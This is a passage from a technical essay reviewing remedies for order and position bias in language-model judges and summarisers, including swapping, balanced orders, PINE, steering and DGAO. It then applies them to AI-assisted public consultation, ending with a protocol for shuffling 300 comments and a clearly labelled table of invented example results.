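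Swapping also fails if coming first helps one argument more than the other. Suppose A is better by 0.4 in log-odds, and coming first adds 1 for A but 2 for B. A's log-odds are 1.4 when it comes first and −1.6 when it comes second. The average is −0.1, so B wins. Yin and colleagues found that the favoured position depended on how good the options were, which makes unequal effects plausible. However, they compared only options of similar quality.

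Swapping the order of the answers may improve consistency more than accuracy. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested averaging over both orders on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. On the full set, averaging left two small models within about a point of their mean accuracy in the two orders. On the reasoning questions, Qwen 1.5 7B again matched its mean, but Llama 3 8B scored 69.0%, four points below its mean.

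### Orders for more than two arguments

Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders. Instead of trying them all, one can use just ten by rotating the list, moving the first argument to the end each time. The rotations put every argument in every position once, so averaging the results cancels out an advantage tied to position. But argument 1 comes immediately before argument 2 in nine of the ten rotations, so if a strong argument makes the next one look weak, averaging will preserve most of that effect.

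A balanced design varies the neighbours too. For four arguments, these four orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

In this set of orders, each argument appears in each position once and immediately follows every other argument once. The set also includes the reverse of each order, so each argument comes before any other in exactly half the orders. Ten arguments can be balanced in the same way with ten orders, so balancing requires no more calls than rotation.

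Averaging over random orders also works, but less efficiently. If order alone gives a score a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over ten random orders still has a standard deviation of about 3.

All of these designs suit scores and verdicts, which a program can average through any interface. Ten written summaries have to be combined some other way, and if a model combines them, the order in which it reads them could affect the result.

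### Scoring each argument separately

A model that scores each argument in a separate call can't favour the one it sees first. Scoring ten arguments this way takes ten calls, while judging every pair in both orders takes 90. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey recommends scoring items separately against well-defined criteria when the goal is to rank them.

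A model that scores each argument separately misses anything that only a comparison would show. It can give full marks to two paraphrases of the same argument, and it scores a rebuttal without seeing the argument it answers. Whole-number scores also leave many ties. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much comparison can matter. They had Llama 3 8B read two answers in parallel, so that neither affected how the model read the other, and then choose between them. On reasoning questions it chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with an average of 73.2% over the two normal orders. Some of that loss probably comes from the unfamiliar input format, but a model that scores answers in separate calls would have even less chance to compare them.

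Order effects can also recur within a call that scores several criteria. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that moving a criterion up or down the list changed its score. In one of Padolsey's tests, a model gave an argument 5.0 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4.0 when it scored several together. Scoring one criterion per call stops the criteria from affecting each other's scores, but multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria.

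Merging the assessments is the other weak point. If a model reads ten separate assessments and writes an overall judgment, their order can affect the result again. A program can add the scores instead, but addition counts a repeated argument twice. It can also exaggerate the total if the model overreacts to individual results, as every model tested by Igoe and colleagues did.

### Estimating each judge's bias

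Swapping cancels the bias separately for every pair. A statistical model can instead estimate it once for each judge, from all of that judge's verdicts. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each item a score and each judge a position term, b:

log(odds that the first-shown item wins) = score of first − score of second + b

The method can estimate b even if no pair ever appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named item shown first each time. Each item's score is added once and subtracted once, so the scores cancel and the three log-odds add up to 3b. Users can therefore use their calls to compare new pairs instead of repeating old ones in reverse.

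Cai and colleagues tested this on more than 410,000 judgments of chatbot answers by 21 models, three of them accessed through commercial interfaces. For five order-sensitive judges, they kept mostly judgments made in one display order, with only 5% of comparisons swapped. Rankings that pooled the verdicts and ignored order then became markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL's stayed stable. DIAL also uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the ranking closer to people's preferences, so the full method requires human labour as well as model calls.

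The method's weakness is its single position term, b. If a judge favours the first of two good options but the second of two bad ones, no single value of b describes its bias, and the method would correct some pairs in the wrong direction. Cai and colleagues leave richer models of position and ties to future work.

Each judge also needs its own correction for position bias, because a shared one would not suit models that lean in opposite directions. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated a position term of +1.08 for one small Qwen model and −1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Shown two equally good answers, the Qwen model would pick the first about 75% of the time and the Gemini model about 21% of the time.

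Comparisons alone provably can't reveal a judge's preference for longer answers. If long answers keep winning, the verdicts are equally consistent with those answers being better and with the judge favoring length. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. One solution is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare each version with other answers.

Correcting for a bias that a judge doesn't have can make results worse. With a simulated unbiased judge, a model that corrected for both length and position found 79% of the best answers, compared with 86% for a model that made no correction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the loss to estimating a length preference whose true value was zero. This is a good reason to test a judge for bias before applying a correction.

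### Instructions and labels

Telling the model to ignore order adds almost no overhead and works with any interface, but it has very little effect. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 3B in its prompts not to consider the order of the text. Across five tasks, the request changed accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Consistency, the share of eight shuffled prompts that produced the model's most common answer, changed by less than 0.3 points.

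In Padolsey's tests, which included commercial models that were recent at the time, a similar instruction could backfire. When the options were labeled (A) and (B), telling the judges to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 points. The effect differed with other labels.

Changing the labels helped more. Across eight models, the judges picked "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points but often did not remove it. These labels need no extra model calls, so users can combine them with swapping the order of the responses.

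Other settings available to commercial users are no substitute, because reasoning modes did not reliably help on close disputes and withholding risky answers leaves the bias in the rest.

### Making attention ignore order

The remaining remedies change the model itself, so they need open weights or the developer's cooperation.

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, introduced set-based prompting, which removes the two sources of information about order in a transformer. It gives every argument the same starting position, so if the instructions occupy positions 1 to 100, every argument starts at position 101. It also changes the attention mask so that no argument can draw on another, though the question at the end can still draw on all of them. Attention combines information by adding it up, so the output provably can't depend on the order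 of the arguments.

The guarantee can lower accuracy because the models never saw this format in training. On exam questions, Llama 2 models scored about as well as they did with a typical order of the options, or better, but Llama 3 scored as badly as it did with the worst of the 24 possible orders. The method takes slightly less computation than a normal prompt because it skips some of the attention calculations, but each family of models needs its own code.

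Numbering the arguments breaks the guarantee that order won't affect the result, because a label like "Argument 1" indicates position. Processing the arguments in groups also weakens it, because those within each group still have an order. However, in a test with an answer hidden in one of ten documents, processing the documents in a few parallel groups seemed to work better than separating all ten.

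Extra training can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained models on the set format and found that accuracy improved significantly, including on tests not used in the training.

Set-based prompting prevents the model from reading one argument in light of another. Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, lets the model read each argument in light of all the others. The model processes each argument as if it came last, ranks the others by their relevance to it, and treats the most relevant as the nearest. The ranking uses attention scores calculated without position information. None of these steps uses the user's order, so the output can't depend on it, as with set-based prompting.

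The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions for five of the nine models tested:

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

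Wang and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 points over shuffled answers in most cases, but that baseline looks too low. Shuffling shows each pair in one of the two orders at random, so accuracy should be near the average of the first two columns. For four of these models, the shuffled accuracy is below both columns. For Llama 3 8B, PINE scored 73.4%, only 0.2 points above the average of 73.2%. Over all nine models, using the average as the baseline cuts the mean gain from about 7 points to about 3.5. On the full benchmark, the gain is less than 1 point.

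PINE took about twice as long as a normal prompt when judging two answers, which is roughly as long as judging them in both orders. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long. When finding an answer among documents, its accuracy was 1.2 points above the normal prompt's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. The evidence therefore supports PINE more as a way to remove order effects than to improve accuracy.

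Chu and colleagues got much worse results when they tried PINE on Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on all five tasks, and consistency also fell, to as low as 50% on maths problems. But if PINE works as designed, a model at temperature zero should give the same answer in every order, so consistency should be 100%. The problem was therefore probably in how they applied the method, and the test is weak evidence about the method itself.

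### Correcting attention and sorting documents

Attention calibration is less drastic. *Found in the Middle* proposed splitting the attention a document receives into a part due to relevance and a part due to position, then removing the position part. According to Wang and colleagues, this assumes that the two parts add together. If position matters more for some documents than for others, subtraction will leave some bias.

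Attention sorting uses the same measurements to rearrange the prompt. The model starts to answer, and a program measures how much attention each document received and moves those that received the most to the end, where a model with recency bias uses them best. Repeating this five times works well, but the model has to start its answer again each time.

*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether calibration could make one round of sorting enough. An automated research system carried out the study and wrote most of the paper. For each prompt, the system estimated how much attention each position normally attracts, corrected the measured attention accordingly, and sorted the documents once. The prompts were about 28,000 tokens long, and only one document in each contained the answer.

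| | Llama-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round, corrected | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction made no difference to the first model, which already placed the right document almost perfectly after one round. In the second model, which has a strong recency bias, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. That figure may be too high, because the settings were chosen using the same questions as the reported results. Both models are from the Llama 2 generation, so these effect sizes may not apply to newer models.

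Sorting is a remedy for missed passages, but it could make a model weigh arguments less well. If the model already focuses more on one side, moving that side's arguments to the favoured position would increase its advantage.

### Steering the model away from the first document

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tried to directly correct how models weigh conflicting documents. They built 5,781 example conflicts and tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three types of conflict had a correct answer, and three called for a balanced summary.

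Each document's contribution to a summary was estimated by how much adding the document raised the likelihood of the model's summary, averaged over all combinations of the other documents. The first document contributed the most in all seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it accounted for 35.0% of the total when the documents held opposing views, compared with about 22% for an equal share. When the documents described different people with the same name, it accounted for 69.0%, about twice an equal share.

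Their remedy changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They first recorded the activations when the model read each document alone and took the average as a neutral point. They then recorded the activations when it read all the documents together. They averaged the difference between these activations and the neutral point over a fifth of the examples, which gave them a fixed direction towards the neutral point. They pushed the model's activations in that direction at every step as it wrote its answers to the other examples.

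Accuracy rose on all three types of conflict with a correct answer, in both models they steered. The table also includes an existing method that increases a model's reliance on its documents in general, without trying to balance them:

| Model and type of conflict | No steering | General steering | Steering towards balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
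| Llama 3.1 8B, changes over time | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning | 35.7% | 42.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, misinformation | 51.8% | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, changes over time | 63.2% | 65.5% | 64.1% |

Yang and colleagues take the gains as causal support for their account of position bias. But in Llama, general steering achieved more than half of the improvement on every type of conflict, so much of the improvement may come from the model using the documents more, whatever their order. The steering direction also reflects every other difference between a short prompt with one document and a long prompt with several. A more direct test would reverse the order of the documents and check whether steering lowers the flip rate.

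Steering made the documents' contributions to the summaries more equal in five of six comparisons and less equal in the sixth. On the conflicts with correct answers, the share of statements that the documents supported fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. Steering needs access to a model's activations, so it doesn't work through a commercial interface. The larger of the two steered models had only 20 billion parameters.

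The paper also reports that shuffling the documents did not help, because "Evidence 1" still contributed the most. It is unclear whether that label means the document shown first or the one originally listed first. If it means the one shown first, the result confirms the bias but does not show that averaging over several orders would fail. If it means the one originally listed first, the document's content may explain its influence better than its position does.

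### Training on shuffled prompts

Chu and colleagues found that training models to ignore order, by showing them each question with the material in several orders and the same correct answer, often made them more consistent but less accurate. The models learned to give the same wrong answer more often. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, by as much as 15.6 points.

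Their own method, DGAO, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. For each question, the model answers eight shuffled versions and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training signal combines two comparisons, one between the group of eight and the rest of the batch and one between each answer and its own group:

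signal = ½ × (group average − batch average) + ½ × (own reward − group average)

With equal weights, the group average cancels out, leaving half the difference between the answer's reward and the batch average. The main experiments used equal weights, so DGAO gave no separate reward for stability. It rewarded correct answers in every order, and a model that is always correct is also stable. DGAO still differs from GRPO, a common method that compares each answer only with others in its group and so gets no training signal from a group of eight correct answers.

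The gains over ordinary training were modest. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, by 0.05 to 3.8 points, and consistency rose in 14, by at most 3.5 points. In one of the best results, Llama 3.2 3B gave its most common answer in 6.8 of the eight orders on average, up from 6.5. Giving the group comparison a weight of 0.8 raised consistency on that task further, from 84.7% to 87.5%, but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.8%.

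Training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model this way took nearly four times as long as ordinary training. The trained model needs no extra calls or computation, so the method could take less computation overall than swapping for anyone who runs enough prompts. Users of a commercial model would depend on its developer to do the training.

DGAO also needs questions with known answers, which policy disputes lack. Rewarding consistency alone would not solve this, because a model that always favoured the same side would get the full reward.

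## What does this mean for AI-assisted deliberation?

Public bodies and researchers already use language models to summarise what large groups of people think. The little direct evidence on whether order matters in this work is mixed. One experiment found that summaries leaned slightly towards whichever article came first, while another found no consistent trend across lists of up to 1,000 comments. Neither tested whether reordering the material changes a summary's conclusion. For a consultation with a few hundred comments, the organisers could afford to run that test themselves.

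### What the models read, and in what order

Polis, an online platform for large discussions, mostly avoids the problem. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the software uses the votes to place participants on a two-dimensional map, group those who are close together and find statements with broad support. No language model has to read the statements for this, so the order in which a model reads them can't bias the result. The risk arises when a model drafts the report, as researchers have also tried with Polis.

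Sensemaker is a set of tools from the Google unit Jigsaw. In the version that Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* covers, a language model identifies topics, sorts statements into them in batches, summarises each topic and writes an overview based on those summaries. For the sections on agreement and disagreement, the software selects statements by their votes and leaves out any with fewer than 20 votes. Order could therefore affect which topics and themes the model finds, but it has less influence on which statements count as common ground. The documentation doesn't mention shuffling the statements.

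A newer version, which Jigsaw published as a proof of concept, summarises quotes into opinions, opinions into topics and topics into an overview. It also scores each quote for qualities such as reasoning and curiosity, and by default shows the highest-scoring quotes first. Jigsaw used Sensemaker in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents suggested ideas for their county's 25-year plan.

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a small group of people with different views might all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), one model in the system writes candidate statements, for example 32, from the group's written opinions. A second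 model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes the system's forerunner, a model that wrote 16 candidates for each group of four or five people. The researchers shuffled the opinions at random for each candidate, partly to make the results less dependent on order, and reshuffled them between rounds of training. In a group of five, each opinion would come first for about three of the 16 candidates on average, with about a 3% chance of never coming first.

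The vote adds some protection. The second model predicts each person's ranking from that person's own opinion, so a draft that underweights someone's opinion because of its position should place low in that person's predicted ranking. But the winner can only come from the drafts put to the vote. According to Tessler and colleagues, the later system had no special mechanism for producing varied candidates beyond rejecting exact duplicates. It is therefore unclear whether that system kept the shuffling.

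At least seven US federal agencies also report using AI to help analyse public comments on proposed rules, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). US courts expect agencies to respond to significant comments, so leaving an argument out of a summary could cause legal problems as well as being unfair to the person who made it.

### Summaries of summaries

Tessler and colleagues suggest extending the Habermas Machine to 1,000 people by dividing them into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then within each of ten clusters of ten tables, and finally across all ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of everyone's views.

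Shorter prompts should also make the model less likely to miss an opinion. But a weighing bias could build up from level to level. Suppose the model gives the first of ten items twice as much weight as each of the others. Someone who comes first at their table, at a table that comes first in its cluster, in the cluster that comes first overall, gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the weight of someone who never benefits:

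| Times a person benefits from first place | Number of people | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 729 | 1 |
| Once | 243 | 2 |
| Twice | 27 | 4 |
| Three times | 1 | 8 |

The 271 people who benefit at least once hold 45% of the total weight. Nobody has measured whether real systems compound a bias like this. Asking participants to approve each statement could correct some of it. Drawing a new random order at every level would keep the same people from being favored in every run, but each run would still weight people unevenly.

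The way people are grouped can matter even without an order effect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people share an objection, and each table's statement includes only views that at least two people at that table hold. The objection survives the first round if the objectors fill ten tables, but disappears if one sits at each table.

### Experiments on summaries

The clearest direct evidence of an order effect comes from a study of news summaries. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, arranged 120 articles about abortion in 40 sets of three. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.

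Ma then compared each summary with its three source articles using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Summaries were closer to an article when it came first. Moving an article from second place to first raised its score by an average of 0.038 if it supported abortion rights, 0.027 if it was neutral and 0.024 if it opposed them. Scores for second and third place did not differ clearly. Position explained about 7% of the variation in scores for supportive and neutral articles and 4% for opposing ones.

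Two other measures, one based on shared sequences of words and the other on whether the article supports the summary's statements, showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. These results are weak evidence that order has no effect on wording or factual support, because Ma's test treated all the scores as unrelated even though every article appeared twice in each position. Comparing each article only with itself would remove the differences between articles and probably detect smaller effects.

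It is also hard to know what a difference of 0.03 means to a reader. A summary might open with the first article's framing and still give each side equal space, or it might present one side's case more fully. Ma did not test whether the different versions would lead readers to different conclusions. The study also covers only one model and one topic.

In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) had models summarise tweets from three groups, written in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Changing the order of the groups had little effect on the quality of the text, but it significantly changed how fairly the summaries represented each group. An organiser who checks only whether a summary is clear and fluent could therefore miss unfair representation.

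Organisers shouldn't assume that the first comments in a list have an advantage, because the first position isn't always the best in other tasks. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model combined answers from five others that differed in accuracy, and it did better when the most accurate model's answer came last than when it came first. The questions had correct answers, so the result may not apply to opinions.

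### A flat trend across 1,000 comments

Zhu and colleagues ran the test closest to a real consultation. They collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions, such as tipping and health insurance, and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people rated summaries, and the researchers used their ratings to train a small model to score summaries. One of its scores, representativeness, estimates how well a summary captures a particular person's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

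To look for position bias, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised the first 500 opinions on each question and then all 1,000. The researchers averaged the representativeness scores in groups of 20 neighbouring opinions and plotted the averages in list order. The curves rose and fell without a consistent trend, so they concluded that position was not a major source of bias in this setting.

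Their introduction lists sensitivity to input order among the study's main findings, but the analysis in the appendix does not support this. The claim may be left over from an earlier draft. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) have already repeated it in *Position*, where they cite the study as showing that summaries are sensitive to order. Pei and Pentland also worked on the original study. The appendix should count for more than the introduction because it contains the measurements.

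Even so, the flat curves could hide an effect limited to the first few comments, though they are good evidence against a steady rise or fall along the list. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, comparing the first 500 comments with the last 500 would usually detect a difference of about 0.03. But the average for a group of 20 would have a standard error of 0.034. If the first five comments each gained 0.1, their group's average would rise by only 0.025, too little to distinguish from random variation.

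The appendix also doesn't mention reshuffling the comments. Without reshuffling, a low score at one position could just mean that the comment there expressed an unusual opinion. More importantly, a test that uses only one order can't directly detect an order effect.

A flat curve could even hide a reversed conclusion. Suppose supporters and opponents of a plan are equal in number and evenly mixed along the list. In one order, the summary leans towards the supporters, who score 0.65 on average while opponents score 0.55. In another order, the summary leans the other way and the scores swap:

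| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' average score | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Opponents' average score | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Average in any mixed group of comments | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both curves would be flat at 0.60, even though a council could reach opposite decisions depending on which summary it read. Detecting this requires comparing the summaries' conclusions.

### Biases that remain in every order

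Shuffling comments can't fix a bias that affects the same people wherever their comments appear. Zhu and colleagues asked participants in the two larger surveys whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. With all 1,000 opinions in the prompt, every model's summaries represented the participants who said yes less well than they represented the others. The gap was about 0.02 on the AI question and up to 0.08 on tariffs. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in average score across four quality measures.

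The gap also appeared when the researchers identified minority opinions automatically on all ten questions, averaging 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions. Some gap was almost inevitable, because their method picked out comments whose meaning was far from the others, and a short summary will naturally resemble the most common views. A fair summary can give a rare opinion less space than a common one, but the people deciding on a policy may still need to know the opinion exists.

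Models can also raise different concerns from the public. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules and asked models how proposed rules should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points in the real comments. The models' feedback tended to be general, while people cited specific evidence and their own experience. Most models agreed more with government bodies, matching up to 68% of their claims, than with labour unions, where the figure was as low as 26%. Asking the models to take on different personas did not remove the difference.

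These models were writing their own feedback rather than summarising comments, so a summariser with the real comments in its prompt might be less biased. But if it did treat union arguments as less important, it could do so whatever order the comments were in, and the summaries would agree while sharing the same fault. Agreement across orders is therefore necessary for fairness but doesn't prove it.

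### What does an equal hearing require?

In voting theory, a rule is anonymous if the result depends only on which ballots people cast, not on who cast them, so rearranging the ballots doesn't change the result. The same standard is reasonable for a summary of public comments. Some comments deserve more space because they contain more evidence or raise a new point, but when a comment arrived shouldn't affect how much space it gets.

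A single random shuffle gives everyone an equal chance of a good position, but some comments still get better positions, so the people who wrote them have more influence on the summary that officials read. Using several shuffles makes that influence more equal.

Elections offer a precedent for both randomizing and rotating the order. California draws the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of candidates on the ballot, which gives candidates an equal chance of being listed first. In statewide races, the order then rotates from one district to the next so that each candidate gets a turn at the top.

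The lottery also let Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai measure the effect of order in California's statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. In primaries, being listed first helped candidates of every kind, and Ho and Imai estimated that it might have changed the winner in about 9% of those races. In general elections, it significantly helped only minor-party candidates and those running for nonpartisan offices, probably because most voters in a general election can choose by party and so rely less on other cues. Model judges are similarly most sensitive to order when there is little else to distinguish the options.

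Rotating the order of candidates on ballots works because millions of people vote, so the advantages of different positions roughly cancel out in the total. A consultation with one summary uses only one order of comments, so rotating them achieves little unless the model summarises them several times.

### Who controls the order?

If organisers always present comments in the order they arrived, an advocacy group that knows which positions have an advantage could time its submissions to get them. Ranking comments by quality instead requires someone to define quality. Jigsaw's scores for reasoning and curiosity may help readers find thoughtful contributions, but they could also favour people who are used to writing in that style. According to its instructions, the newer Sensemaker passes the scored quotes to the summarising step, so it would be worth checking whether the scores also affect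 the order in which the model reads them.

The order of comments also affects human participants. Enríquez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which people read comments that started close to their own views and gradually moved further away. This order made them feel better represented and made the process seem fairer. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that AI could adjust the order for each participant. That might encourage people to read opposing views, but it could also make a process feel fairer without giving anyone's comments more influence on the result, so organisers should judge perceived fairness and influence separately.

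Random orders can also be abused if outsiders can't check them. Suppose opinion is close, and 30% of possible orders lead the model to report that most people oppose a plan. An official who wants that result and secretly tries five random orders has an 83% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), and could then truthfully claim to have shuffled the comments. To prevent this, organisers can commit in advance to setting the order with a public random number, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the deadline, and to publishing every resulting summary.

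### A protocol for 300 comments

Suppose a town receives 300 comments on a plan to close its main street to cars. The organisers could do the following:

1. Before the deadline, publish the model, the prompt, the number of summaries and the method for choosing random orders.
2. After the deadline, combine near-identical comments and note how many people sent each one, since repetition can sway a model without adding evidence.
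3. Have the model label each comment separately as for, against or neither, and count the labels.
4. Draw five random orders and add the reverse of each, so that every comment comes before every other in exactly half of the ten orders.
5. Have the model summarise each order twice. Each summary should state the overall balance of opinion and list the main claims, with the numbers of the comments that make them.
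6. Count how many summaries include each claim, and check the claims against the comments they cite.
7. Publish the counts with the final report, including the claims on which the summaries disagreed.

The two summaries of each order separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. Here are invented results for three claims:

| Claim | Orders where both summaries include it | Orders where only one does | Orders where neither does |
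|---|---|---|---|
| Shops would lose customers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buses would take longer | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The street would be noisier at night | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The claim about shops is in every summary. The claims about buses and noise are each in 11 of the 20, but probably for different reasons. Two summaries made from the same order nearly always both include the bus claim or both omit it, so its inclusion seems to depend on the order. If order made no difference, the pairs would differ this rarely on a claim found in 11 of 20 summaries only about 1.5% of the time, though with 30 claims to test, one such result could still be luck. For the noise claim, the pairs differ as often as chance would predict, so its inclusion seems to vary by chance whatever the order.

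Both claims belong in the final report if the comments support them. The pattern is more useful for deciding what to do next. More shuffles will help show how much the bus claim depends on order, and a clearer prompt that specifies how many comments a claim needs might settle the noise claim.

The headline needs the same treatment. Suppose labelling each comment separately gives 139 for the plan, 143 against and 18 neither, while 14 summaries describe opinion as divided and six report that most people oppose the plan. The organisers should lead with the count and mention that the summaries disagreed. The count doesn't depend on the order of the comments, but it can contain labelling errors, so a person should check a sample. It also covers only the people who chose to comment, who may not be typical of the town.

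Even with ten orders, the model can miss a claim. If it includes a claim in only 10% of orders, there is about a 35% chance that the claim will be absent from all ten, and a claim it always ignores will never appear. The organisers should therefore also compare every comment with the finished report. The scoring model from Zhu and colleagues can do this in about 0.03 seconds per comment, or nine seconds for 300. Its scores correlate only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.5, so they are better for choosing which comments a person should reread than for certifying the report.

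A person should write the final report from the table of claims, because a model merging the 20 summaries could introduce a new order effect.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Generating twenty summaries instead of one is inexpensive, even though it takes about twenty times as much computing. Jigsaw estimated that finding topics, sorting statements and summarising a discussion of about 1,000 statements cost less than a dollar in total at April 2025 prices, so running the whole process twenty times would have cost under $20. The older version of Sensemaker already includes a command that repeats the summary several times to test its consistency, so adding a shuffle should not be difficult.

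People's time is a bigger constraint. If each of the 20 summaries lists 15 claims, someone has to match 300 claims with one another, as many as there were comments. For a consultation this small, a careful official could reasonably read all the comments instead. The protocol becomes more useful as consultations grow, because 20 summaries of 10,000 comments would still contain only about 300 claims. A model could also do the matching while people check a sample. In Spangher and colleagues' much larger project, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the models' labels across eleven steps, including matching claims.

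Organisers can also start with three orders and try more only if the summaries differ in substance, as long as they announce that rule in advance. A federal proceeding can attract more than 20 million comments, too many to process repeatedly. In that case, the agency could test several orders on a random sample and use the result to decide how far to trust the full summary.

Organisers can shuffle the comments before a model reads them and still group the results by theme in the published report, which makes it easier for people to follow. However, the model may also summarise better when related comments are together, which would be a reason not to shuffle them.

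If grouping the input improves the summaries, the organisers can keep the groups, shuffle the comments within each one and change the order of the groups between runs. They should also vary the grouping at least once, because a model that sorts the comments may produce different themes when it reads them in a different order. Jigsaw found that Sensemaker put statements in the same topics about 90% of the time on repeated runs. At that rate, about 30 of 300 comments could change topic between two runs even without a shuffle, so the organisers would need to measure that variation before attributing differences to order.
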